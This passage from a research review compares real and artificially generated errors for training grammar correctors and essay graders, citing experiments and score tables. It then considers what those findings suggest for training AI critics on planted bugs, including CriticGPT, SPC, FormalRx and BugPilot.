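The source language made little difference to the systems' errors. The good Czech system, for example, resembled the poor Czech system much more than it did Czech learners. Hashemi and Hwa suggest that the systems shared a model of English, which biased them all in similar ways.

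Their method exaggerates the contrast in word choice. A program compared each translation with a single human one and counted nearly every difference as an error. In one of their examples, it marked "resolve" as an error because the human translator wrote "solve". To avoid this problem, they looked at article errors alone, but found little effect of the source language there either. The translation systems date from 2012, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes.

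Such errors can still be useful. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the corrector trained with round-trip translation scored only half a point below the one trained with back-translation once both had trained on plenty of real data.

### Language models as error generators

Kiyono and colleagues and Htut and Tetreault trained neural generators from scratch on between about 500,000 and just over a million corrected sentences. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) used only 9,000 to 33,000. They started with 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 that had already had extra training in Estonian, Ukrainian or German, and tuned them to turn corrected sentences into faulty ones. They used the tuned models to add errors to a million sentences per language, then trained a second copy of Llama as a corrector, first on these sentences and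 then on the human data.

They repeated this with two smaller generators, the translation model NLLB and the general-purpose model mT5, each with a little over a billion parameters. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 four examples and prompted it to add errors to 100,000 sentences. The table shows the correctors' F0.5 scores. All the correctors except the one in the first row are the same kind of Llama model, and their final stage of training used human data.

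| Artificial errors | Estonian | Ukrainian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 67.40 | 68.17 | 76.3 |
| None | 67.54 | 72.12 | 74.31 |
| 1 million sentences, spellchecker noise | 68.14 | 72.92 | 75.85 |
| 1 million, mT5 | 68.57 | 72.51 | 74.77 |
| 1 million, NLLB | 69.73 | 72.30 | 76.28 |
| 1 million, Llama | 69.97 | 74.09 | 76.75 |
| 100,000, GPT-3.5 | 67.63 | 72.49 | 75.58 |
| 100,000, Llama | 67.91 | 72.12 | 76.25 |

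Luhtaru and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 6 points over earlier systems, although the German gain in this comparison is under half a point. Much of the largest gain, for Ukrainian, comes from using Llama as the corrector, since it beat the earlier system by four points without any artificial errors. Compared with training on human data alone, Llama's artificial errors added 2.0 to 2.4 points and spellchecker noise added 0.6 to 1.5. Learned errors therefore beat noise by 0.9 to 1.8 points, a little less than in most of the English experiments. The difference is statistically significant for Estonian and German, but nobody could check significance for Ukrainian because its test set is closed.

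Training an error generator isn't always worth the effort. mT5's errors did worse than spellchecker noise in two of the three languages. NLLB nearly matched Llama in Estonian and German but did worse than the noise in Ukrainian, probably because its preprocessing replaced the special quotation marks that are common in the Ukrainian data.

Training on human data again narrowed large differences in score. Before that step, the German corrector trained on mT5's errors scored 54.96 and the one trained on Llama's scored 71.29, but afterwards they were two points apart.

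Training on 100,000 sentences with errors from a tuned Llama worked about as well as training on 100,000 with errors from a prompted GPT-3.5. Scores with Llama's errors were 0.7 points higher in German, 0.3 higher in Estonian and 0.4 lower in Ukrainian. A million sentences with spellchecker noise beat 100,000 with GPT-3.5's errors in all three languages, so quantity mattered about as much as the source of the errors. Prompting GPT-3.5 for the Ukrainian sentences cost $172, and GPT-4 Turbo would have cost about $1,350.

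### Cleaner errors that train no better

Luhtaru and colleagues also had 100 Estonian sentences from each language model annotated in the same way as real learner text. Some of the models' changes were not errors a learner would make. In these cases, a model had invented content, dropped words needed for the meaning, swapped in a synonym, made an optional change, corrected a mistake in the original, or made a word unrecognisable. The table shows these problems as a share of all changes.

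| Problem | Llama | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content or lost meaning | 22.7% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Synonym | 6.2% | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Optional change | 10.8% | 4.7% | 9.1% |
| All problems | 45.7% | 34.3% | 25.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the best generator by this measure and Llama the worst, but the training results don't follow that order. Llama's errors were as useful for training as GPT-3.5's, or slightly more useful. In a smaller experiment, with as many artificial sentences as human ones, correctors trained on GPT-4 Turbo's errors were slightly worse than those trained on GPT-3.5's in Estonian and German, and about as good in Ukrainian.

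One explanation is that Llama's mix of error types was closer to that of real learners because it had learned from their sentences. This may have made up for its many changes that weren't proper errors, some of which a corrector can learn to ignore when it is later trained on human data. The sample is small and covers only Estonian, but the result suggests that reading a generator's output may not be a reliable way to choose one.

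Correctors were also weak on the types of error that were scarce in their training data. The language models produced too few word-order and missing-punctuation errors, and correctors trained only on their output found few of these errors. The same correctors did nearly as well as a corrector trained on human data, or better, on misspellings and wrong noun and verb forms, which were common in the artificial data.

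### Which errors prompted models overproduce

A prompted model has no learner corpus to imitate, so its mix of errors depends on the prompt and on what the model has learned about typical errors. The first prompt that Luhtaru and colleagues tried produced no errors of some types. They then listed the types they wanted, added examples and raised the temperature setting, which makes the output more varied.

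About half of the grammatical errors in the data that Zhang and colleagues made for phone keyboards involve verbs, followed by missing words (15%), plurals (10%) and capital letters (5%). Their printed example, "a store that have nice furnitures", has the sort of mistakes that grammar books warn about, as one might expect from a model told to act as a teacher. The researchers had to use separate rules to add the slips that people make on a touchscreen. The data was still useful in practice. Google trained its production corrector on all of it, and then on a mixture of its older data and the new examples most like what users type. Measures such as how often users accepted a correction were between 2.47% and 7.18% higher than with a corrector trained on the older data alone.

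Asking for one type of error at a time gives more control but creates other problems. *RoLegalGEC* describes a trial in which the researchers asked language models to give an adjective in a Romanian legal sentence the wrong degree, as in "most official" for "official". A Romanian model with 7 billion parameters often left the sentence unchanged or altered the wrong part of speech. GPT-4o inserted the English word "most" when prompted in Romanian, and wrote the equivalent of "the most Official Gazette" when prompted in English. The researchers judged the latter the best result. It is ungrammatical in context, but the Official Gazette is a publication, and it is hard to imagine a lawyer making this mistake with its name.

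The finished Romanian data set has the opposite bias to Google's. Verb errors make up less than 2% of it, while misspellings make up 26% and word-order errors 21%, because the developers generated those two types with random noise. They left 70% of words unchanged in that step, compared with 81.5% in a collection of real errors from the Romanian media. They chose the lower figure to include more varied errors while keeping the text readable.

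Developers can also give the model statistics from real learners. Qwaider and colleagues did so in *Enhancing Arabic Automated Essay Scoring with Synthetic Data and Error Injection* (2025). They measured how common 13 kinds of error were at each proficiency level in a corpus of Arabic essays, then used these frequencies to add errors to essays written by GPT-4o. Grading programs trained on the essays with errors sometimes did better than those trained on the error-free originals.

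In *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, Nguyen (2026) instead tuned a generator to write whole English essays with each error marked and corrected in the text. A program then removed the marks. A second generator learned from the same training essays without marks. With the largest training sets (2,000 essays for one corpus and about 70% of all the texts for the other two), the grading program did better with the first generator's essays in 11 of 12 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they apply several measures to each of three corpora. With 50 or 100 essays, marking the errors brought no clear benefit.

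Even this generator made fewer errors than learners do, except near the top of the proficiency scale. This shortfall matters more in grading than in correction, because the number of errors is evidence of a writer's level.

Similar problems arise outside language learning. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models could produce many kinds of faulty programs for tasks students struggled with, but that some of the faults did not reflect real misconceptions.

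### Can a score predict which data will work?

Training a corrector on artificial errors is a slow way to test them, and it doesn't show what is wrong with them. *Evaluation of large-scale synthetic data for Grammar Error Correction* (Bannihatti Kumar, 2022) proposes three measures that don't require training a corrector: reliability, diversity and distribution match.

Reliability is the share of sentence pairs that look as though a person made the errors. To measure it, Bannihatti Kumar trained a classifier on 500,000 pairs. Half came from learner corpora, and a program made the rest by inserting implausible errors, such as "associating" in place of "abandon". The classifier then sorted samples from three data sets into human-like and implausible pairs. For each data set, Bannihatti Kumar took a corrector already trained on real data and trained it further on 50,000 pairs from one of the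 two classes. The test for the back-translated data came from a different domain, so its scores can't be compared with the others.

| Source of errors | Pairs classed as reliable | F0.5, reliable pairs | F0.5, unreliable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged corruption model | 17.63% | 40.64 | 36.6 |
| Rules | 9.61% | 48.35 | 46.67 |
| Back-translation | 26.22% | 15.10 | 10.25 |

Within each data set, correctors trained on the pairs that looked human scored 1.7 to 4.9 points higher than those trained on the pairs that did not. Between data sets, the relationship was reversed. The rule-based errors looked the least human, yet a corrector trained on even the less human-looking of those pairs scored six points higher than one trained on the tagged model's human-looking pairs.

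The classifier's design probably explains this. Its implausible examples came from the same word lists as the rule-based data, so it may have learned to recognise those lists more than implausibility in general. It could still be useful for filtering one generator's output, but not for choosing between generators. Bannihatti Kumar also doesn't report how the correctors scored before the additional training, so even the reliable pairs may have made them worse.

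Diversity is the spread of errors across ERRANT's types. Removing unreliable pairs hardly changed diversity for the tagged model, but in the back-translated data the share of punctuation errors rose from 30% to 52%. Filtering for realism can therefore leave a data set much less varied. Bannihatti Kumar didn't test whether diversity predicts a corrector's score.

Distribution match compares the mix of error types in the artificial data with the mix in the test data. The evidence for it comes from a corrector that scored 46.13 after training on human-corrected text from the test's domain, but 14.01 and 15.10 after training on two artificial data sets with a different mix. The human data also had the right subject matter and genuine errors, so the comparison is weak evidence about the mix. Stahlberg and Kumar varied only the mix and found that matching it hardly mattered. Ye and colleagues'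 closeness measure, which compares specific edits and not just types, has better support, but only for correctors trained solely on artificial data.

### Do the best correctors still use artificial errors?

The leading systems for English no longer train on artificial errors. The Gemma 2 model in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* scored 78.70 on the BEA-2019 test after training on just two human-corrected datasets, FCE and W&I+LOCNESS, which together contain about 63,000 sentences. In 2026, *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* came within 0.4 points of that score without training a model. Its best prompt gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a list of what to correct and what to leave alone, five examples, and several sentences to correct at once.

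The choice of language model now makes more difference than the realism of artificial errors did. With the same training, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 77.41, while the older Llama 2 with 13 billion scored 72.69. That 4.7-point gap is larger than any lead that learner-like errors kept over generic noise once a corrector had plenty of real data. These models can already produce correct English. They mostly have to learn when to leave a sentence alone, and artificial errors help little with that.

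The human data also has flaws. The developers of the Gemma corrector used another language model to tidy the spacing in the corrected sentences, and it also changed the wording in 6 to 8% of them. An annotator checked a sample and found that most of the changes fixed real errors the original annotators had missed. At least one in 20 of the "correct" sentences in these corpora therefore still contains an error.

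Artificial errors remain useful where models are small or real data is scarce. Stahlberg and Kumar found that pre-training on artificial errors in German, Spanish, Romanian and Russian helped most with small models and in the languages with the least human data. Google's phone corrector, for example, has to be small enough to run quickly and cheaply, and Romanian legal writing had no corrected corpus before *RoLegalGEC*.

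## Does success on artificial errors carry over to real ones?

When real data is scarce, developers may have only artificial errors to train and test a system on. The system may then handle real errors badly, and its score on artificial errors may not reliably predict its score on real ones. These two problems don't always occur together, because an unrealistic test could still show which of two systems is better.

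### Replacing real errors with artificial copies

Foster and Andersen (2009) compared real errors directly with artificial copies. Their program, GenERRate, inserts errors from a list into correct sentences. An entry in the list might be to delete a determiner or to replace "an" with "a", and each entry can specify how common the error should be. To imitate the Cambridge Learner Corpus, they extracted about 13,000 errors from its annotations, mostly defined by parts of speech, and recorded how often each occurred.

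They then trained a simple classifier to tell faulty sentences from correct ones, but not to locate or correct the errors. They trained each version on 438,150 corrected sentences and 454,337 faulty ones. The faulty sentences were learners' originals, GenERRate's copies, or half of each. The test used about 89,000 other sentences from the corpus, roughly half of them faulty.

| Faulty sentences in training | Accuracy | Faulty sentences detected | Correct sentences accepted |
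|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 61.3% | 42.6% | 80.8% |
| Artificial | 55.1% | 30.7% | 80.5% |
| Half real, half artificial | 60.0% | 38.2% | 82.7% |

Training on copies instead of real errors lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. That is a large loss, because calling every sentence faulty would already give an accuracy of 51.0%. The classifier trained on real errors beat that by 10.3 points, and the one trained on copies by only 4.1. Almost all of the loss came from missed errors, since both classifiers wrongly flagged about one correct sentence in five.

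Foster and Andersen attribute the misses to errors that GenERRate didn't produce. The copies lacked learners' recurrent misspellings. They also lacked errors that depend on whether a noun is countable, a common source of mistakes, because the part-of-speech labels didn't make that distinction. The researchers had excluded tense errors on purpose, because changing "She walked home" to "She walks home" leaves a correct sentence. This also ruled out errors like "When I was a high school student, I go to bed at one o'clock", which are common in learners' English.

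They take the mixture's result as a sign that artificial errors could supplement real ones. The experiment doesn't test this, because the mixture, which did slightly worse than real sentences alone, replaced half of the real sentences instead of adding to them. To see whether the artificial half added anything, they would have had to train another classifier on just the real half. Later generators have come closer to matching real errors, with Stahlberg and Kumar's best only 2.4 points of F0.5 behind.

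Training on artificial errors can even work better than training on real ones, at least in another task. *Scrambled text* (2024) describes language models trained to correct text-recognition errors in scanned documents. A model trained on artificial errors did better overall than models trained on several sets of real ones. But on heavily corrupted text it dropped to third, while a model trained on one of the real sets went from last to first.

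### More errors detected, more false alarms

Foster and Andersen also tried to improve a detector that had done poorly on real errors. Wagner, Foster and van Genabith (2009), in *Judging grammaticality*, had trained classifiers to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. They made the faulty training sentences by taking sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of mostly native English, and introducing four kinds of error equally often: wrong agreement, missing words, extra words, and misspellings that form another word. The classifiers were 55 to 70% accurate on artificial errors and significantly less accurate on real learners' sentences.

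To make the artificial errors more realistic, Foster and Andersen studied 200 sentences that learners had spoken in class. They listed 89 errors, most often wrong noun or verb number and missing articles, and inserted them into 440,930 sentences from the British corpus. Where the old program had written "Biogas production production is growing rapidly", the new one wrote "Biogas productions is growing rapidly". They tested the classifiers on 4,095 other spoken sentences, all with errors, and on corrected versions of 310 of these.

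With the new errors, the classifier detected 51.6% of the faulty sentences instead of 37.0%, and its overall accuracy rose from 39.8% to 52.4%. But it accepted only 63.2% of the correct sentences, down from 76.8%. That drop hardly affected overall accuracy because 93% of the test sentences were faulty. If half of them had been correct, accuracy would have been 56.9% with the old errors and 57.4% with the new ones. In a text with nine correct sentences for every faulty one, accuracy would have fallen from 72.8% to 62.0%.

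The more realistic errors therefore seem mainly to have made the classifier more likely to label a sentence faulty. They may also have made it better at distinguishing faulty sentences from correct ones, but only a comparison at equal false-alarm rates could show that.

### Learning rules or memorising patterns

No set of artificial errors can include every mistake learners will make. This would matter less if a corrector learned the rules behind the errors. Someone who knows why "Every dog run" is wrong can also correct "Every dog smile". Mita and Yanaka (2021), in *Do Grammatical Error Correction Models Realize Grammatical Generalization?*, tested whether a corrector can generalize in this way. They define an error correction pattern as a wrong form together with its correction, such as "run" and "runs". They compared the corrector's performance on patterns it had seen in other sentences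 during training with its performance on unseen patterns of the same error type.

They did this with two kinds of data. The first came from a small set of grammar rules that generated both the correct sentences and the faulty ones, such as "Some white dogs ran quick". The vocabulary had 15 words in each of five classes, and there were 50,000 sentence pairs for each error type. The second came from about two million pairs of real learner sentences, which yielded between 18,779 and 68,002 pairs per error type. The corrector was a standard translation network without pre-training, because with pre-training they could not have known which patterns the network had already seen. The table gives F0.5 scores.

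| Type of error | Generated, seen | Generated, unseen | Drop | Real, seen | Real, unseen | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 99.61 | 46.05 | 53.56 | 87.84 | 6.28 | 81.56 |
| Verb form | 99.17 | 56.93 | 42.24 | 86.36 | 6.28 | 80.08 |
| Word order | 99.09 | 84.00 | 15.09 | 74.89 | 9.25 | 65.64 |
| Word formation ("quick" for "quickly") | 98.44 | 29.35 | 69.09 | 87.77 | 3.83 | 83.94 |
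| Noun number | 97.47 | 65.55 | 31.92 | 83.75 | 12.49 | 71.26 |

The corrector had mostly memorised patterns. On real data, it corrected very few errors it hadn't seen before. In the generated sentences, it could usually detect an unseen error but often failed to supply the right word. Word order errors were easier to correct there, probably because the corrector only had to move words, without knowing their other forms.

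Scores on the generated data greatly overstate how well the corrector would handle real errors. It scored 84.00 on unseen word-order errors in generated sentences, but the same kind of network scored 9.25 on real sentences. The generated sentences have simple structures and a tiny vocabulary, and the corrector had trained on thousands of very similar ones. Nagata, Kimura and Hanawa (2022), in *Exploring the Capacity of a Large-scale Masked Language Model*, also point out that the position of the error is often obvious. An adjective used in place of an adverb, for example, almost always comes at the end of the sentence, so a corrector could do well by checking the last word without learning what an adverb is.

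Real sentences also tend to contain other errors, which make the target error harder to correct. For unseen noun-number errors, F0.5 was 24.16 when the sentence had no other error and 12.49 when it did. For verb forms, the scores were 12.33 and 5.47. Word order was again the exception, with slightly higher scores in sentences that had other errors.

However, the drops on real data probably exaggerate the problem. Mita and Yanaka trained on patterns that occurred more than once and tested on unseen patterns that occurred only once. A mistake that occurs once in two million sentences is likely to involve a rare word or an unusual correction, so it would be difficult even for a corrector that had learned the rule. Mita and Yanaka also controlled the vocabulary less strictly in the real data, so some of the words may have been unfamiliar.

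A few examples of a pattern can help a lot. In the generated data, F0.5 for correcting "smile" to "smiles" rose from 44.16 with no examples to 48.14 with one and 58.77 with two. This supports using artificial errors that cover many different words, even if each error appears only a few times. It also fits the higher recall Felice got from general noun-number patterns.

### What pre-training changes

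Pre-trained language models seem to need fewer examples because they have already learned a lot of grammar. Nagata and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a model pre-trained on a large amount of English text, to detect five types of error that they had inserted into sentences from the *New York Times*. One type was a preposition after a verb that doesn't take one. They trained BERT on errors with verbs such as "discuss" and "mention", and tested it on errors with other verbs, such as "visit" and "approach". After training on phrases like "discussed about", BERT could detect the error in "visited in Atlanta". With eight examples, it also found more than half of the errors in which a preposition comes before the subject ("In the restaurant serves good food"), at a precision of 0.80.

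This result is much better than Mita and Yanaka's, although BERT only had to detect the errors, which was also the easier part for their corrector. But BERT did worse when Nagata and colleagues tested it on essays by Asian learners of English. Its scores on the essays stopped rising after about eight artificial examples of each error type, so adding more wouldn't have closed the gap.

Nagata and colleagues suggest that the essays were harder because a sentence often contains several errors, sometimes of different types, and because the target errors are much rarer there. In the artificial test, 1,000 of the 1,200 sentences contained a target error, while the essays had about one preposition error for every five sentences. Rarer errors tend to lower precision, as they did in the website text of Flachs and colleagues, because a system has more chances to raise a false alarm when more sentences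 have no error to find.

### Real mistakes in a newspaper

The clearest evidence on using artificial errors as a test comes from a different task, finding factual errors in grammatical text. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections published by Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper. Typical errors were naming Washington State instead of Oregon State and giving a company's sales instead of its operating profit.

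The researchers wrote programs to imitate seven common categories of error by replacing names, numbers, dates, units and other words. They used these programs to make 1,100 faulty test cases from articles published in December 2020, and added 100 cases with nothing replaced. For comparison, they took 147 real errors from the published corrections. They left out errors in tables and figures, and errors that replacing a word could not fix.

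OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was given six examples and asked to mark the wrong words or, in a separate test, the sentences that contained them. The table shows F1 scores.

| What GPT-5.4 had to find | Artificial replacements | Real corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 52.0 | 16.9 |
| Sentences with an error | 43.8 | 10.6 |

Iwamoto and colleagues think the real errors were harder because they depend on background knowledge that the article doesn't state and follow more complex patterns than controlled word replacements. They describe the artificial test as a first step, not a substitute for real corrections.

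Every real error in the test could be fixed by replacing a word, so complex patterns can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that newspaper editors had already removed most of the obvious mistakes that journalists presumably make, while nobody removed the obvious errors that the programs inserted into finished articles. In one artificial error, a chain of shops "decreased" from 306 to 693. In another, SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm for 300 million yen instead of 3 trillion. A reader can notice the first from the sentence alone and the second with a rough idea of what such companies cost. A real error that gave a firm's capital as 30 million yen instead of 35 million is much harder to notice.

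GPT-5.4's results on the artificial errors support this explanation. It did best on errors it could detect from the surrounding text, and much worse on errors that required knowledge of the world. It also did relatively well on wrong units and on numbers with too many or too few digits, which often produce absurd statements.

A different mix of the same categories is unlikely to explain the gap. In a parallel test on Wikinews articles, GPT-5.4's lowest word-level score for any category was 34.0, for dates, still twice its score on the real corrections. Faulty test cases don't explain the gap either. A manual check found 30 artificial cases that contained no factual error and 75 that were recognisable from bad grammar or the replacement alone, such as a reporting period "from April to April".

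On the artificial errors, GPT-5.4's word-level precision was 78.7 and its recall was 38.8, so it was usually right about the words it marked but missed most errors. Iwamoto and colleagues report only F1 for the real corrections, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 missed more errors there or raised more false alarms.

They also trained two smaller models on artificial replacements. The better one, Qwen3-Swallow-8B, improved its word-level F1 from 10.9 to 36.2 on the artificial test. They didn't test the trained models on real corrections, so they can't rule out that some of this gain came from learning how the programs choose their replacements.

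### Can an artificial test rank systems?

An artificial test that makes every system look too good could still identify the best one. In Mita and Yanaka's experiments, scores for unseen patterns were highest for noun number and word order and lowest for word formation, in both generated and real data. The generated data thus roughly showed which error types would be hardest, although its scores were five to nine times too high.

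*Grammatical Error Correction for Low-Resource Languages* (Keita, Bremang and colleagues, 2024) compares several systems for Zarma, a West African language. The data contained 248,000 sentence pairs with errors generated by a script and 2,000 with errors that native speakers had inserted. A translation model called M2M100 did best on both. Its GLEU score, which measures how closely the output matches a reference correction, was 0.79 on the script's errors and 0.76 on the native speakers' errors. But the native speakers also made their errors on purpose, so we can't tell from this how well the ranking would hold for unintentional mistakes.

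The ranking also depended on the kind of error. On 3,539 sentences with typing errors from the script, a rule-based program got 96.27% of its proposed corrections right, compared with 78.90% for M2M100. The program also wrongly changed fewer correct words, 2.5% against 4.2%. Its dictionary came from the same collection as the test sentences, which must have helped. When native speakers judged how well the systems corrected logical and grammatical errors, M2M100 averaged 3.0 out of 5, while the rule-based program got 0.4 for logical errors. Keita and colleagues didn't test any of the systems on entirely correct sentences, so false alarm rates could differ in ordinary text.

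Developers also use tests to choose between training methods. In *Synthetic Alone*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2023) argue that a method that helps with real data can do harm when all the data is artificial. Adding noise to the training data raised the score of a corrector trained on real data from Lang-8 from 55.60 to 58.04, but mostly lowered the scores of correctors trained and tested on Korean sentences that a program had turned into speech and back into text.

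If this were generally true, an artificial test could lead developers to reject useful methods. But the "noise" the researchers added to Lang-8 was correct sentences paired with themselves, while the noise they added to the artificial data was more errors, such as characters split into their parts. The opposite results may therefore come from the different kinds of noise rather than from the difference between real and artificial data.

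## What does this suggest for training AI critics?

To train an AI critic, a developer needs answers with known errors. Models make plenty of natural errors, ones that nobody asked for, but people have to find and confirm each one, which takes time and expertise. Planting an error in a good answer avoids that work, as it does in GEC.

The GEC experiments may therefore help developers decide how to plant errors. This is an inference, because the comparison doesn't appear in the papers on CriticGPT and the main critics that followed it, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

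### CriticGPT

OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the procedure:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, mostly in Python, and edits it to introduce subtle bugs.
2. The contractor describes each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code.
3. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, which discourages bugs that are too easy.
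4. They compare four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made up of their own descriptions. They rate whether each critique mentions the planted bug, whether it complains about problems that don't exist, and how good it is overall.
5. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

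In GEC, a corrector learns to output the original sentence, but CriticGPT doesn't have to reproduce the contractor's description of the planted bug. The planted bug mainly gives raters something definite to look for, and they agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew of a particular bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect inconsistent ratings were the cause. If so, training on planted bugs improved performance on natural ones because the planted bugs came with reliable labels, whether or not they were realistic.

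Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each task. The second test used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a rater had noticed. On these bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time.

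The human reviewers CriticGPT competed with did better on natural bugs, so the drop from 80% to 63% doesn't show that CriticGPT is worse at finding them. McAleese and colleagues found that the natural bugs in their test were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to spot, which makes sense because a person had already spotted each one. The planted bugs weren't typical of the mistakes models make. Neither set represents the natural errors that people overlook, for which a critic would be most useful.

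The comparison with ChatGPT is better evidence that the choice of planted bugs mattered. CriticGPT compared more favorably with ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, at least before the developers added a search step that picks the best of 28 critiques. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without that search step, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, though ChatGPT had also had more training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT whose training was closer to its own.

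### Later critics and natural errors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a critic to judge individual steps in mathematical solutions. The critic first learned from about 21,800 critiques of steps that people had labelled right or wrong. A second model, the generator, learned to turn correct steps into faulty ones by training on pairs of right and wrong steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the critic for catching the generator's errors and the generator for making errors that the critic missed.

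This second stage improved the critic on three tests of natural errors. On ProcessBench, its average score rose from 70.8 to 77.7. For the other two tests, the table shows the percentage of steps the critic judged correctly before and after training on planted errors.

| Test | Average, before | After | Correct steps, before | After | Wrong steps, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 71.0 | 75.8 | 67.8 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 76.9 |
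| DeltaBench | 54.9 | 60.5 | 45.9 | 68.2 | 64.0 | 52.8 |

On DeltaBench, the critic improved only because it raised fewer false alarms, and it caught fewer errors than before. Chen and colleagues also didn't train a critic for equally long on additional natural errors. Their results therefore show that training on planted errors after natural ones helps, but not that planted errors are as good as natural ones.

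*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain on natural errors. Its critic checks translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Lean can confirm that a translation is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a translation can look right but mean something else.

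The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 plant 28 types of error in 17,825 correct translations, which gave them 52,521 usable faulty ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether a translation is correct and, if it isn't, to classify, locate and correct the error. The table compares its verdicts with those of the same model before this training. The natural errors come from the ConsistencyCheck collection. The second row is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

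| | Planted errors, before | After | Natural errors, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty translations flagged | 87% | 84% | 64% | 65% |
| Correct translations flagged | 66% | 18% | 32% | 27% |
| F1 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 56.5 | 59.6 |

F1 shows little of the improvement on planted errors, because about three quarters of the translations in that test are faulty and a critic that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 86. The improvement was mainly a large drop in false alarms, and little of that drop carried over to ConsistencyCheck.

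Part of the gap between the two tests also comes from their different shares of faulty translations. Only about a third of the translations in ConsistencyCheck are faulty. If the trained critic had flagged the same percentages of faulty and correct translations as in the first test, its F1 would still have fallen from 88 to about 76. The remaining drop of 17 points must come from other differences, such as the kinds of error or the statements.

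Smaller models gained more. The F1 of a version with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 50.3 to 58.6 on ConsistencyCheck and from 42.6 to 54.1 on EPLA, another collection of natural errors. The larger version didn't improve on EPLA (50.7 before, 50.2 after), though some of EPLA's labels are unreliable.

The most discouraging result concerns models that check their own work. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to solve four-digit multiplications and 4×4 sudokus step by step. They planted one to four wrong steps in a fifth of the training solutions, following each with an acknowledgment of the mistake and the correct step. They designed the multiplication errors to imitate the ones models make. For at least 95% of the natural errors they checked, the program that generated the artificial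 errors produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries.

They then gave each trained model a solution that stopped just after an error, to test whether it would detect the error. The natural errors came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
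| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, the share of errors the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the planted errors had the right form but not the right context. A model tends to go wrong at steps that are hard for it, while the program planted errors at random steps, but more complex ways of choosing the steps didn't help either. Perhaps a model tends to judge its own wrong answers to be correct, in which case a critic built from a different model might do better. In GEC, training on natural errors after artificial ones closed most of the gap between crude and lifelike errors, but Wu and colleagues didn't include this second stage.

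Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, directly compared more and less natural ways of making bugs, although they trained models to fix bugs, not to criticise code. They told a coding agent either to plant a bug or to add a feature, and in the second case kept the result if it accidentally broke something. They then further trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which they had already trained on other bugs, on about 1,200 successful repairs of either deliberate or accidental bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, training on the accidental bugs raised the model's success rate from 49.9% to 51.9%, while training on the deliberate ones did not change it.

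That gain is only about ten problems, and the same kind of training on accidental bugs didn't help a model with 14 billion parameters. The accidental bugs were also harder and changed an average of 4.2 files, compared with 1.3. Bugs recovered from programmers' real edits raised the score to just 50.7%, so difficulty may have mattered more than whether the bugs arose naturally.

### Cover many types of error

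Correctors did best on the types of error they were trained on, and Koyama and colleagues improved theirs by adding more types. CriticGPT's neglect of rare bugs looks like the same problem. The exact proportions of each type seem less important, since an even mix worked about as well as the test's own mix in Stahlberg and Kumar's largest experiment. A developer of critics probably needs a good list of error types and enough examples of the rare ones, but not precise figures for how common each type is.

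Studying natural errors is a sensible way to draw up a list of error types. Wang, Huang and colleagues looked at about 2,000 faulty translations before choosing their 28 types. In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted 14 types of error in the work of teams of AI agents. Other researchers had derived those types from more than 150 real failures. Kong, Zhang and colleagues report that training on the planted errors also improved results on a separate benchmark of real failures.

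Asking a model for bugs can produce a narrow range of them. Most of the deliberate bugs in *BugPilot* involved either inconsistent stored data or two parts of a program unintentionally sharing an object, and the prompt had suggested mainly bugs of this sort. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) instead trains a model on programmers' real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into faulty code. This is close to back-translation in GEC, and should produce errors that nobody thought to list.

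Variety alone is unlikely to help. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, random noise produced the most varied errors but trained the worst corrector. Changing random characters in a program would similarly produce many different faults, but most would stop the program from running, so they could be found without a critic.

### Set the error rate by the cost of false alarms

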